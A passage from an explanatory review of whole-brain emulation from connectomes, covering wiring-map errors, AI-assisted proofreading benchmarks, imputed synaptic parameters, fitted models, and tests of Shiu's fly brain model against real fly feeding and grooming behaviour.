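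The choice of detector and cut-off also changes the map. When Bates and colleagues checked 4,648 detections, fewer than 10 percent of those smaller than five image points were real, compared with 89 percent of the larger ones, so they discarded the small ones. A later detector, trained on more data from BANC itself, found 259 million links, up from 218 million. These counts do not measure how such a change would affect a trained circuit.

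Errors in the map can also lead researchers to mislabel cells. Bates and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of the neurons they matched to a known type have the wrong label, mostly because proofreading is incomplete. The wrong label almost always names a similar type from the same developmental family, but a modeller who chooses which cell to stimulate by its label may still sometimes stimulate the wrong type.

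The order in which proofreaders correct a map determines which errors remain. They usually split segments that were wrongly merged, then review a list of places where two segments may belong together, and finally try to attach orphans, which are fragments connected to nothing. They generally start with the orphans that have the most synapses. In BANC, proofreaders worked outwards from cell nuclei and nerves, then examined orphans with more than 100 outgoing synaptic links. They brought 150,841 neurons to a standard at which the main branches are right but small ones may still need correction. The remaining errors are therefore mostly on the many small fragments.

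Proofreading FlyWire took an estimated 33 person-years, somewhat less than BANC or the male fly map. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that proofreaders had made 1,046,656 edits to the MICrONS mouse map by September 2024. Some cells were still far more complete than others because teams had corrected the ones they needed for their own studies. Reilly and colleagues estimated that labelling a cubic millimetre entirely by hand would take about 30,000 person-years. A mouse brain is some 500 times larger, and *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that proofreading one would cost billions of dollars.

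### Automated correction

Autoproof, the system that Huang and colleagues built at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, learns from decisions that proofreaders have already made. Its main component is a neural network that takes a small block of the microscope image and the outlines of two segments, and predicts whether a proofreader would join them. The team trained the network on 40,000 decisions and tested it on 20,000 others, a fifth of which were joins. At one setting, 90 percent of the joins it proposed were correct. A proofreader who checked only those proposals would review a fifth of the test cases and find 90 percent of the true joins.

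Huang and colleagues then ran the system on about a million orphans that no one had examined, each with 10 to 100 synapses, and accepted 200,000 attachments without a person checking each one. This saved about four person-years of work and raised the share of synapses with both cells identified by 1.3 percentage points. They chose a threshold with an expected error rate below 3 percent, based on a manual review of 2,000 proposed attachments. That rate still allows nearly 6,000 fragments to be attached to the wrong neuron. For most purposes the 194,000 correct attachments outweigh these errors, but the errors are merges, which add false connections where the map would otherwise have had gaps.

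PATHFINDER, from Google's connectomics group, tries different ways of assembling fragments and uses a classifier to check whether each result is shaped like a real neuron. In mouse cortex it made about a tenth as many errors on axons as the best earlier methods. To train the classifier better, Rieger and colleagues built MoGen, a model that generates artificial neuron fragments. Januszewski and Rieger (2026) report in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that experts could not distinguish these fragments from real ones. When artificial examples replaced a tenth of the implausible shapes in the training data, errors fell from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre of axon.

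That 4.4 percent improvement would save up to 157 person-years of correction work on a whole mouse brain. If correction time is proportional to the number of errors, about 3,400 person-years would remain. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains several kilometres of wiring, so even at PATHFINDER's error rate, its wiring map would have millions of errors.

General-purpose AI models were weaker at first. In *ConnectomeBench*, Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025) tested models such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on pictures of reconstructed segments from the fly and the mouse. O4-mini chose the correct one of two candidate repairs for a split 82.8 percent of the time for the fly and 79 percent for the mouse. The models generally struggled to recognise merges.

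*ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026), the much larger successor to that test, contains 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. A single specialised network trained on these decisions matched human accuracy both at repairing splits and at identifying merges. Its stated confidence was also reliable on tissue like its training data, so a laboratory could accept its decisions in clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. Accuracy and calibration fell on unfamiliar tissue, but the researchers could predict the size of the drop from how different the tissue was.

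*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (September 2026), tested models that take both images and text. Without fine-tuning, most of the 19 open models did no better than guessing on synapses. Two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both since superseded, did better at proofreading neurons but reached only 57 percent on merges in the fly. After fine-tuning, the open model Gemma 4 12B reached 95.0 percent on splits and 90.9 percent on merges in the full ConnectomeBench2 test, level with the specialised network's 94.2 and 91.1. In a smaller test on species absent from the training data, it recognised merges better than the best specialist network, scoring 77.3 percent against 66.9 in human tissue and 82.7 against 74.7 in zebrafish.

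These percentages average the accuracy on faulty sites and on sound ones, but a whole brain has far more sound sites. Suppose one site in a hundred contains a merge and a model is right 91 percent of the time on both kinds. Among 10,000 sites, it finds 91 of the 100 merges but also flags 891 sound sites. If software cut the neuron at every flag, it would make almost ten false splits for each merge it repaired. A person could instead review the flagged sites, about a tenth of the total, and reject the false flags before any cuts are made. *Probe-EM* (2026) combines software and human review in a similar way for splits and reduced proofreading time by 33.4 percent.

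### When lost synapses become lost connections

Analysts often ignore connections with fewer than five detected synapses, because false detections tend to produce weak ones. Bates and colleagues use this cut-off in parts of their analysis. It makes the loss of connections depend heavily on their strength. If the software detects each synapse independently with a probability of 70 percent, a true connection of $n$ synapses survives with probability

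$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{\,n-k}$$

If each synapse has an independent 70 percent chance of being detected, and a connection is kept only when at least five of its synapses are detected, then a connection of five synapses is kept with probability $0.7^5$, or 17 percent. For a connection of ten synapses, the probability is 95 percent.

A split removes all the synapses on a branch at once, so the losses aren't independent. The table compares independent misses with a case in which the detector is perfect but each branch has a 30 percent chance of being cut off. The average loss is 30 percent of the synapses in every column.

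| True synapses | Independent misses | All on one branch | Divided between two branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% survive | 70% survive | 49% survive |
| 10 | 95% | 70% | 91% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 70% | 91% |

The weakest connections are more likely to survive when synapses are lost a whole branch at a time than when they are lost separately, because a branch that isn't missed keeps all of its synapses. Strong connections are more likely to be lost this way: one with 20 synapses on a single branch disappears 30% of the time, whereas independent misses would almost never remove it. Spreading the synapses over two branches restores most of the protection, so it helps that connected fly neurons usually meet on more than one branch.

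### Random and systematic error

A neuron that adds up many inputs averages out independent errors. Suppose each of 100 equal inputs has a typical error of 30 percent, and is as likely to be too high as too low. The errors partly cancel, so the typical error of the sum is $30/\sqrt{100}$, or 3 percent. With 10,000 inputs it would be 0.3 percent. A uniform error doesn't shrink this way. If every input is 1 percent too weak, the sum is 1 percent too weak however many inputs there are. With 10,000 inputs, this small uniform error therefore changes the sum more than the large random errors do.

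Real errors are often somewhere in between, because a bad section or a type of cell that the detector handles poorly affects many synapses at once. If each input has a typical error $\sigma$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the typical error of the average of $n$ inputs is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If individual inputs have errors of 30 percent and those errors have a correlation of 0.1, the combined error for 100 inputs is 9.9 percent, and adding more inputs never brings it below 9.5 percent. An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how far a circuit's output will shift unless we also know how correlated the errors are.

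Automation may make errors more correlated, because a model applied to a whole brain repeats the same mistake wherever the tissue looks the same, whereas two human proofreaders make somewhat different mistakes. If laboratories use that model for every brain they map, the mistake will appear in every map, and comparing the maps won't reveal it.

Averaging gives less protection when a circuit depends on a difference between two large quantities, as the balance between approach and avoidance does. A neuron with 100 excitatory inputs and 90 inhibitory ones, all of equal strength, has a net excitation of 10. Independent errors of 30 percent on each input give a typical error of about 4.1, or 41 percent of the net signal. Weakening all the inputs by 1 percent still changes the net signal by only 1 percent, because both sides shrink together. But if only the excitatory inputs are 1 percent too weak,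 the net signal falls by 10 percent. If they are 10 percent too weak, it disappears, and with any larger loss the neuron receives net inhibition where the original received net excitation.

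## Filling in what the wiring map leaves out

Even an error-free wiring map would not be enough to run a copy. Simulating a neuron requires numbers that electron microscopy does not supply, such as the strength of each synapse and the voltage at which each cell fires. Modellers impute these numbers, filling them in with predictions, averages or fitted values. Imputed values can be wrong even when the wiring is right. Fitted values can also hide wiring errors, because fitting tends to adjust the values to compensate for them.

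### What the map does not record

A wiring map records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out that size and cell type predict a substantial part of the strength of some classes of synapse, but that synapses that look alike can behave differently. Neuromodulators also change synaptic strength, and how easily neurons fire, depending on the animal's state, and a brain fixed for imaging does not show which state the animal was in.

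Maps also leave out electrical synapses and ongoing activity, and Minnick and colleagues traced particular failures of their BANC simulation to each. One involved the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump. In a living fly, it drives a leg motor neuron partly through electrical synapses. BANC contains only the chemical part of this connection, 13 synapses across the two sides, or 0.5 percent of the motor neuron's input. In the simulation, the giant fibre fired but the motor neuron did not. When the team manually added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the motor neuron responded, and at 208 it fired once for every spike of the giant fibre.

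Leaving out background activity made a simulated fly turn the wrong way, even with no error in the wiring. DNa02 is a steering neuron with one cell on each side of the brain. In a walking fly, it shortens the strides of the legs on its own side, which turns the animal that way. Neurons in the simulation are silent until something stimulates them, and DNa02 cannot lower a firing rate that is already zero. Instead, it raised the activity of the leg motor neurons on its own side, and the fly turned in the opposite direction. When the team added weak random input to every neuron, DNa02 lowered that activity as it should, although the effect narrowly missed the threshold they had set in advance.

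### Predictions and averages

Images contain some information about unmeasured properties. The most widely used prediction assigns each neuron a transmitter, and with it a plus or minus sign. Minnick and colleagues checked the predicted signs in BANC for 60,448 neurons whose transmitters biologists have verified. The sign was wrong for 2,732 (4.5 percent), mostly in the optic lobe, the visual part of the brain. Predicting the sign is easier than predicting the transmitter, because software that mistakes a GABA neuron for a glutamate neuron still gets the sign right. The error rate may be higher among neurons that no one has checked.

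A low error rate can still badly distort a simulation if the errors include an influential cell. One of the wrongly signed cells is APL, which inhibits the mushroom body in a living fly but excites it in the simulation. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, warns that such errors carry over into the simulated activity.

Kording and colleagues also want to predict synaptic strength and the electrical properties of cells. They propose imaging tissue with its molecules labelled, measuring how the same tissue responds to stimulation, and training a model to predict the responses from the images. The model would give a range of likely values for each property instead of a single guess. The datasets to train it do not yet exist. They suggest testing the method first on the retina, since its inputs and outputs are well understood, and accept that the programme fails if the method doesn't work even there.

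The simplest alternative is to use one value for every cell, as Shiu's model of the fly brain does. That model still works if its single constant for synaptic strength changes by 30 percent. But that test changes every synapse by the same proportion, whereas real cells differ from one another. If the synapses onto one real cell are 30 percent stronger than the assumed value, that cell fires when about 123 of them act at once, instead of the model's 160. The *Connectomes* review concludes that such models can predict the behaviour of populations of neurons but not of single cells. This is a serious limit wherever a few cells control whether an animal approaches or avoids something.

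A compromise is to give each cell type its own value. This preserves differences between types but removes differences between individual animals. The circuit determines how finely the types must be divided, and the best evidence on this comes from a model of fly vision.

### Fitting to a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the pathways that detect motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The strength of the connection from neuron $j$, of type $b$, to neuron $i$, of type $a$, is

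$$w_{ij} = s_{ab}\,\alpha_{ab}\,n_{ij}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses, $s_{ab}$ is the sign and $\alpha_{ab}$ is the strength of a single synapse between those two types. The wiring data supply $n$, and data on transmitters and receptors supply $s$. That leaves $\alpha$ for each pair of connected types, plus a time constant and a resting voltage for each type, which makes 734 unknown numbers. Without the wiring map there would have been more than a million.

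The team found the unknown values by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training 50 times, producing 50 models with the same wiring but different values, and compared the models with 26 published studies of real flies. Biologists know whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the median prediction across the models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect moving bright edges and T5 neurons detect moving dark ones.

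To find out which constraints mattered, the team removed them one at a time. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown properties, the network still predicted whether cells prefer light or dark, but it was poor at predicting which direction of motion they prefer. A network trained with only the connections between cell types, and not those between individual cells, predicted activity poorly. Closely related cells in this circuit could share values, since treating the four subtypes of T4 as one type, and the four subtypes of T5 as another, did no harm. But treating all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another made the predictions as poor as those from random values.

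This is the best demonstration so far that fitting can recover properties no one measured, but it also shows how fitting can go wrong. In a living fly, the subtype T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the 50 models, but in others it responded to downward motion or had no preference. The average error on the training task was 5.297 for the upward group, 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the group with no preference. The average error was therefore less than half a percent higher in models that reversed the cell's preference than in those that got it right. This was possible partly because two of T4c's input cells had also swapped their responses to light and dark. The network that reads out the motion was trained along with each model, so it could presumably learn to interpret a reversed signal.

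The same thing could happen to the cells that drive approach and avoidance. If modellers fit the cells and the readout together, a cell that drives approach in the original could signal avoidance in the copy, with little effect on the score. Recordings protect against this. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models in which T4c responded to upward motion, the two input cells also had the right preferences.

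Fitting to a task also limits where the values can be trusted, and Kording and colleagues note that they may need refitting if the task changes. Fitting directly to recordings avoids guessing what the circuit is for. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (2026) describes a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, trained on recorded responses to drifting stripes. The model also predicted responses to quite different images, but it depended on extensive recordings from living mice, and such recordings are much harder to obtain for a whole brain.

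### Why many settings fit the same wiring

In theoretical work published in 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar examined how far a wiring map constrains a network's activity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises this line of theory as finding that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many different patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can show which one is correct.

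A single neuron that excites itself is enough to show why. Let $w$ be the strength of its connection to itself, $I$ its input from outside and $g$ its gain, meaning how strongly it responds to whatever it receives. Its steady activity $r$ satisfies $r = g(wr + I)$, so

$$r = \frac{gI}{1 - gw}$$

Suppose the map gives $w = 0.8$ correctly, and the input is 1. The activity settles at 5 if the gain is 1.0, and at about 9.2 if the gain is 1.1. At a gain of 1.25 or more, it grows without limit. A 10 percent error in the gain, which the map doesn't measure, therefore nearly doubles the activity even though the wiring is correct. Without the loop, the same error would change the activity by only 10 percent, but brains contain many such loops.

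One recording is enough to determine the gain in this case. If an experimenter measures an activity of 5 with an input of 1, the gain must be 1.0. In a larger network, a few recordings can constrain many unknowns because each recorded neuron also receives signals from unrecorded neurons, so its activity carries information about their properties too.

The classic demonstration that many different settings can produce one result comes from a small circuit of neurons that drives the rhythmic stomach movements of crabs and lobsters. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of this circuit with different synaptic strengths and cell properties, and found that very different combinations produced almost the same rhythm. Researchers have since found similar results elsewhere. *Degeneracy Explains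 Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* compares model networks of part of the hippocampus, a region of the mammalian brain involved in memory. Four of them had similar activity and did their task about equally well, yet their synaptic strengths differed widely, and in one an entire class of cells never fired.

A copy therefore doesn't need exactly the original's parameter values to behave as the original does, but two circuits that match under one set of conditions may not match under another. When Marder's laboratory later warmed the stomach circuits of crabs, rhythms that had looked alike at ordinary temperatures broke down in different ways in different animals.

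An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two circuits have the same net drive, but one combines weak excitation with weak inhibition and the other strong excitation with strong inhibition. Each step of warming multiplies excitation by 1.5 and inhibition by 2.

| Temperature | Circuit A: excitation − inhibition | Circuit B: excitation − inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 − 2 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
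| Warm | 18 − 4 = 14 | 45 − 40 = 5 |
| Hot | 27 − 8 = 19 | 67.5 − 80 = −12.5 |

At the normal temperature, no measurement of the net drive can distinguish the two circuits. In the heat, one is driven more strongly than before and the other is inhibited. If A is the original and B is a copy fitted to it at the normal temperature, B passes every test at that temperature but does the opposite of A in the heat. A single test in the heat would reveal the problem. Hunger, or the chemical state that follows a fright, could make a copy behave differently from its original in the same way.

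### The digital sphinx

When a model has enough adjustable parts, those parts, once fitted, may produce nearly all of its behavior. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems claimed to have "uploaded" the brain of a fly and published footage of it moving a simulated body, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Two weeks later a University of Washington group led by Bing Wen Brunton posted *The digital sphinx*, in which a worm's connectome makes a simulated fly walk.

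The worm network has about 300 neurons, and its properties stay fixed. The simulated fly body sends sensory signals into it, and a separate artificial neural network, the decoder, converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the parts that connect the brain to the body, rewarding the system for matching the leg movements of real flies. The simulated fly walked convincingly, even though worms have no legs and nothing in their nervous system evolved to control them.

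The obvious explanation is that the decoder learned to walk and the worm network only supplied varied activity. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even a network of 300 neurons has enough randomness to be mapped onto fly legs. Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the fly vision model, said that without published details no one could tell whether Eon's fly was more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, whose brain model many of these projects use, agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

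However, Brunton's group did not test the explanation. They assert in their preprint that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, and a reviewer for the journal eLife asked them to try one, along with a shuffled worm connectome. Another reviewer doubted that the model was meaningless. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending and flies walk by rhythmic stepping, so the decoder may have used a real rhythm in the worm network. The same reviewer suspected that the worm's wiring would be harder to use for less rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight. The sphinx therefore shows that lifelike walking does not require a fly's brain, but the worm's wiring may still have contributed.

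If a decoder has learned from the original's behaviour to approach food, the whole system will approach food whether or not the copied brain has any such disposition, so this behaviour is not evidence that the copy has kept the original's values. The difference may appear only in situations outside the training. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, gives a small example. After the wiring map of the male fly came out, someone posted a video of a simulated fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber. Its maker acknowledged that the system was overtrained on one track and could not play others, and Mineault notes that the system made little use of what it saw.

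### Fixed interfaces and rewired controls

Modellers reply that if the interface between network and body has no trained parts, it cannot learn to compensate for a poor network. They also argue that if shuffling the wiring alone destroys the behaviour, the behaviour must depend on the wiring.

Minnick and colleagues connected their BANC network to a simulated body using two fixed rules with no trained parts. They also built a rewired control that kept each neuron's number of connections and signs but randomised its partners. Across nine arenas with 32 odour sources, the fly with the measured wiring reached 95 percent of the sources and the rewired fly reached 18 percent. A random walk at the same speed would have reached about 7 percent.

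The comparison rules out the explanation that applies to the sphinx, but hand-written rules also contribute to the fly's behaviour. The steering rule uses the difference in odour between the fly's left and right sides to calculate how sharply to turn. The network supplies the valence, the balance between approach and avoidance, which sets the direction and strength of the turn. When the researchers fixed the valence by hand, even the rewired fly reached most of the sources in a smaller test. The experiment is therefore evidence that the wiring produces the preference for the odour, but not the steering. The preference matters more for a question about values.

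A subtler problem is that both networks used the same imputed values, including a strength per synapse that Shiu's group had chosen so that a real fly's wiring would produce feeding. In the run that Minnick and colleagues recorded in full, only 2 percent of the neurons in the rewired mushroom body were active. It might have done better with stronger synapses.

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, calculates how large this advantage can be. Suppose that two wirings are equally good, and that their scores vary across possible settings with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$. A modeller keeps only the fraction $p$ of settings on which the real wiring scores best. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the real wiring will then appear better by

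$$\sigma(1-\rho)\,\frac{\phi(z_p)}{p}$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density and $z_p$ is the cut-off that a fraction $p$ of scores exceed. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.5 and only the best fifth of settings kept, the real wiring appears 7 points better although there is no difference at all.

Such a bias could not easily explain a gap as wide as 95 percent versus 18 percent, but it can reverse closer results. Liu simulated learning in the mushroom body with 200 combinations of seven unmeasured properties. The model had to learn 60 odours in sequence, each paired at random with reward or punishment. The dopamine neurons for reward and for punishment connect to largely separate output neurons. This separation helped under every method of comparison, and mixing them up never improved learning. The effect of the wiring from Kenyon cells to output neurons depended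 on which settings were allowed. The real wiring was more accurate than a version with shuffled cell identities by 0.09 when both used settings chosen for the real wiring, and by the same amount when each used its own best settings. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from living flies, the real wiring was less accurate by 0.09.

Whether the model learned depended on the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to one subtype, α′β′. Imaging of living flies implies a share of about 44 percent. At that value, the model with the real wiring did not learn at all. Since living flies do learn, Liu concludes that the fault lies in the model, not the wiring. A modeller could adjust the share until the simulated fly learned, but the share would then differ from the real fly's, and the model could not safely be used to predict what the fly would come to like or avoid.

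Results from trained models need similar care. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the fly connectome as the structure of a trained controller for a simulated body, and it learned faster than the models they compared it with. But Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that a similar apparent advantage in the fly vision model came from an unfair start, because both the real network and a random one began with values already trained on the real wiring. After five steps of training, the real network's error was 0.514, against 0.698 for the random one. The gap nearly vanished when both began from the same random values. Dhiman looked only at the first ten steps of training, so the wiring could still make a difference in the end.

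A convincing control therefore has to use the settings that work best for the shuffled network, while keeping both networks within the ranges biologists have measured.

### How much detail a summary can replace

No one can measure every molecule in a brain, so every emulation has to leave out detail below some level. This can work if the brain's large-scale behaviour depends on its small parts only through some summary of them, a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap calls scale separation. Engineers, for example, can calculate the flow of air over a wing from the air's pressure, density and viscosity, without tracking individual molecules. If brains are similar, a copy could represent a synapse by one or a few numbers and ignore the proteins that produce its strength.

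Some of the evidence is encouraging. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled nearly every neuron as a single voltage and still predicted the activity of cells across the visual system. The giant fibre's gap junctions work differently from chemical synapses, yet adding one ordinary connection was enough to restore the pathway. The crustacean simulations are also encouraging, since they imply that many differences in fine detail leave the rhythm unchanged.

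The worm provides the most direct evidence that wiring and synapse counts are too coarse a summary of a nervous system. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time in living worms, recorded the responses of the others, and found that the signals differed from what the anatomy predicted. When they repeated the experiment in mutant worms that cannot release certain signalling molecules normally, some responses disappeared. Those signals had been travelling through the fluid between cells, often to neurons with no direct connection to the sender. A worm model built only from synapses will miss these signals, however accurate the map is.

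A modeller could add the missing signals as a second network, with its own strengths and delays, without simulating the molecules that carry them, so scale separation does not necessarily fail. Kording and colleagues suggest testing in the worm whether adding molecular labels to the known connectome improves predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise think only experiments can show which details an emulation needs.

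The answer will also depend on the conditions under which the copy has to match. In the warming example, a summary that records only the net drive of 10 is the same for both circuits, so it fails as soon as the temperature rises. Recording excitation and inhibition separately, along with how each changes with heat, is enough to predict both circuits correctly without describing any ion channel.

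## Fly behaviour predicted from an imperfect map

Shiu's model of the whole fly brain is a crude copy, but 91 percent of its tested predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) compares 164 of these predictions with results from living flies.

### From taste to movement

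The model contains the 127,400 neurons that proofreaders had finished in an early release of the FlyWire map. Feeding is a good test because that map includes the whole circuit, from the taste neurons to the motor neurons that move the proboscis. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. In the model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons on one side made MN9 fire, and it fired more strongly on the opposite side. This fits the behaviour of living flies, which curve the proboscis towards the side where they taste the sugar.

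Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could make MN9 fire. Five of the ten are necessary for a living fly to respond normally to sugar. When each of these five was silenced separately in the model, MN9's firing fell by more than 20 percent for three of them.

To check that the wiring mattered, the team shuffled the connection strengths across the brain while keeping their overall distribution. With sugar neurons firing at 100 spikes per second, MN9 fired in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 shuffled runs. So having the same mix of strong and weak connections is not enough to make MN9 fire reliably. But shuffling damages every circuit at once, so the result doesn't show how much smaller errors matter. The comparison also favours the real wiring, because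 the team had fitted the weight per synapse to it.

The predictions about unpleasant tastes are better evidence, since no one had fitted the model to them. In the model, taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e, which earlier work had linked to an attraction to low salt, suppressed MN9 instead of exciting it. When the team then activated these neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar. The model also predicted that strong bitter input would abolish the response to strong sugar but that Ir94e input would not, and the flies behaved that way.

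Grooming was a separate test of the model. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. From the synapse counts alone, both groups would be expected to activate it. The model predicted that only the first group would, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons blocked the second group's signal.

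### The screen of 106 cell types

The largest test used optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons fire in response to light. The team activated 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region, one type at a time, in ten flies per type, and recorded whether the rostrum moved. They also activated the same types in the model at 50 spikes per second and counted any firing of MN9 as a prediction that the rostrum would extend.

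| | Extended in flies | Did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to extend | 10 | 1 |
| Predicted not to extend | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But 92 of the types have no effect on the rostrum, so a copy with a dead feeding circuit would still score 87 percent by answering "no" every time.

The model did much better than chance at identifying the cell types that extend the rostrum. It found 10 of the 14, whereas 11 types picked at random would include one or two of them. That is a hit rate of 71 percent, though with only 14 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 45 and 88 percent. The result also depends on how strongly the simulated cells are activated. At 10 spikes per second, the model predicted extension for only six types, so it missed at least eight of the 14. At 200 spikes per second, it gave five more false positives than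 at 50.

The overall accuracy is so high because the screen supplies 106 of the 164 predictions. Accuracy on the other 58 is 84 percent, which implies about nine errors, compared with five in the screen.

Any overall score for a copy has this weakness, because most neurons have no effect on any particular behaviour, and most situations do not engage any particular value. Two figures would be more informative: the share of the original's preferences that the copy keeps, and the number it has that the original lacked.

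### Why some predictions failed

Two of the cell types that the model got wrong, Phantom and Tentacular, are probably inhibitory. Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, a neuron that excites MN9. In a living fly, Phantom probably triggers feeding by silencing Scapula, which frees Roundup to fire. This cannot happen in the model, because Scapula is already silent. The wiring may be entirely correct, and the error probably comes from the modellers setting the unmeasured background activity to zero.

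The third type, Usnea, has a strong effect on feeding in flies but almost none in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it signals with neuropeptides, small proteins that can act more slowly and more widely than ordinary transmitters. When they reduced the activity in Usnea alone of a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silent. The map doesn't record neuropeptides, and Usnea signals like an ordinary neuron in the model, so this too is mainly an error of filling.

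The team did not trace any of these three failures to a missing or false connection, although they could not rule out a wrongly predicted transmitter. The taste neurons on one side of the brain were less completely reconstructed, so the team stimulated those on the other side in nearly all the simulations. The 91 percent therefore comes mostly from the better-reconstructed side. When the team did stimulate the less complete side, MN9 still fired more strongly on the side opposite the sugar.

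### Changing the fitted number

Shiu and colleagues raised and lowered the fitted weight of 0.275 millivolts per synapse by 30 percent and repeated all 164 predictions. They also made inhibitory synapses 50 percent weaker or stronger relative to excitatory ones.

| Change | Same prediction as before | Correct in flies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91% |
| Weight 30% lower | 90% | 85% |
| Weight 30% higher | 95% | 88% |
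| Inhibition 50% weaker | 95% | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% stronger | 96% | 89% |

The predictions changed gradually. Lowering the weight by 30 percent altered about 16 of the 164. The clearest loss was in the response to water, where the neurons that taste water became much worse at driving MN9. The team did not test larger changes, so we don't know at what point feeding itself fails.

The test was also more lenient than it looks, because the team raised the firing of the sensory neurons to compensate when they lowered the weight. This is reasonable for finding out which cells belong to a circuit, but it can hide a change that matters in a copy, such as needing a much sweeter drop of sugar water before it feeds.

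The feeding circuit tolerated a 50 percent error in the strength of all its inhibition, but changing the sign of one transmitter did more damage than any of these changes in strength. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, but in the model it always inhibits them. About 24 percent of the neurons in the map probably release it. When the team made glutamate excitatory instead, many predictions held, but bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1 percent to 16 percent. A copy with this error might still extend its proboscis for sugar, but bitterness would no longer stop it.

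### Later tests of the model

Muñoz Arias has since rerun the model on the FlyWire map and obtained 66.5 spikes per second from MN9, where the published model gave 67.0, so the original result does not depend on one group's software. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) used a newer release of the map, dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses and reversed the sign of 44 neurons in the smell pathway. That version fully reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results, partly reproduced 3 and failed on 2. Asis attributes one failure to dropping these connections, which weakened the response to weak sugar.

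Minnick and colleagues ran a harder test by applying the same untuned parameters to the BANC map, which comes from a second fly, before connecting that network to a simulated body. Sugar neurons firing at 200 spikes per second made MN9 fire at only 1.9 spikes per second, compared with about 93 in the published model. When the sugar neurons fired at 100 or below, MN9 did not respond at all. Bitter and Ir94e input still suppressed the weak response. Water alone had no effect, although a thirsty fly extends its proboscis to water.

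The main effects therefore had the same directions in the second map but different sizes. Missed synapses in BANC could explain this, since losing synapses acts much like lowering the weight, and the water response was also the first to weaken when Shiu's group lowered it. A real difference between the two flies could also contribute. Background activity might allow cells like Phantom to work, but adding random input of just 2 spikes per second to every neuron made MN9's response to sugar too weak to pass the team's test.

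No single weight seems to suit every map and circuit. Muñoz Arias used 0.18 millivolts for the male fly, about a third below the original value, because stronger synapses made activity spread too widely. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) used 1.5 millivolts for the visual system, more than five times the original. A modeller who must choose a new weight for each circuit needs to know roughly what the circuit should do first.

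*From perception to valence* (Christie, Dadyala and colleagues, 2025) is the later study closest to the question of values. It examines a single pair of neurons called fox, which carry sweet taste signals towards dopamine neurons involved in reward learning. In the simulation, sugar activated many of these dopamine neurons, and silencing fox almost completely stopped this activity. In living flies, activating fox excited the same kind of dopamine neurons. Flies learned to prefer an odour paired with fox activation, and they drank more from a bitter source when drinking from it switched fox on. With fox silenced, flies could still distinguish sugar from plain agar, but activating their sweet-sensing neurons no longer made them eat more, and they learned less about an odour paired with that activation. Silencing fox therefore left flies able to recognise sweetness but removed part of what makes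 it rewarding.

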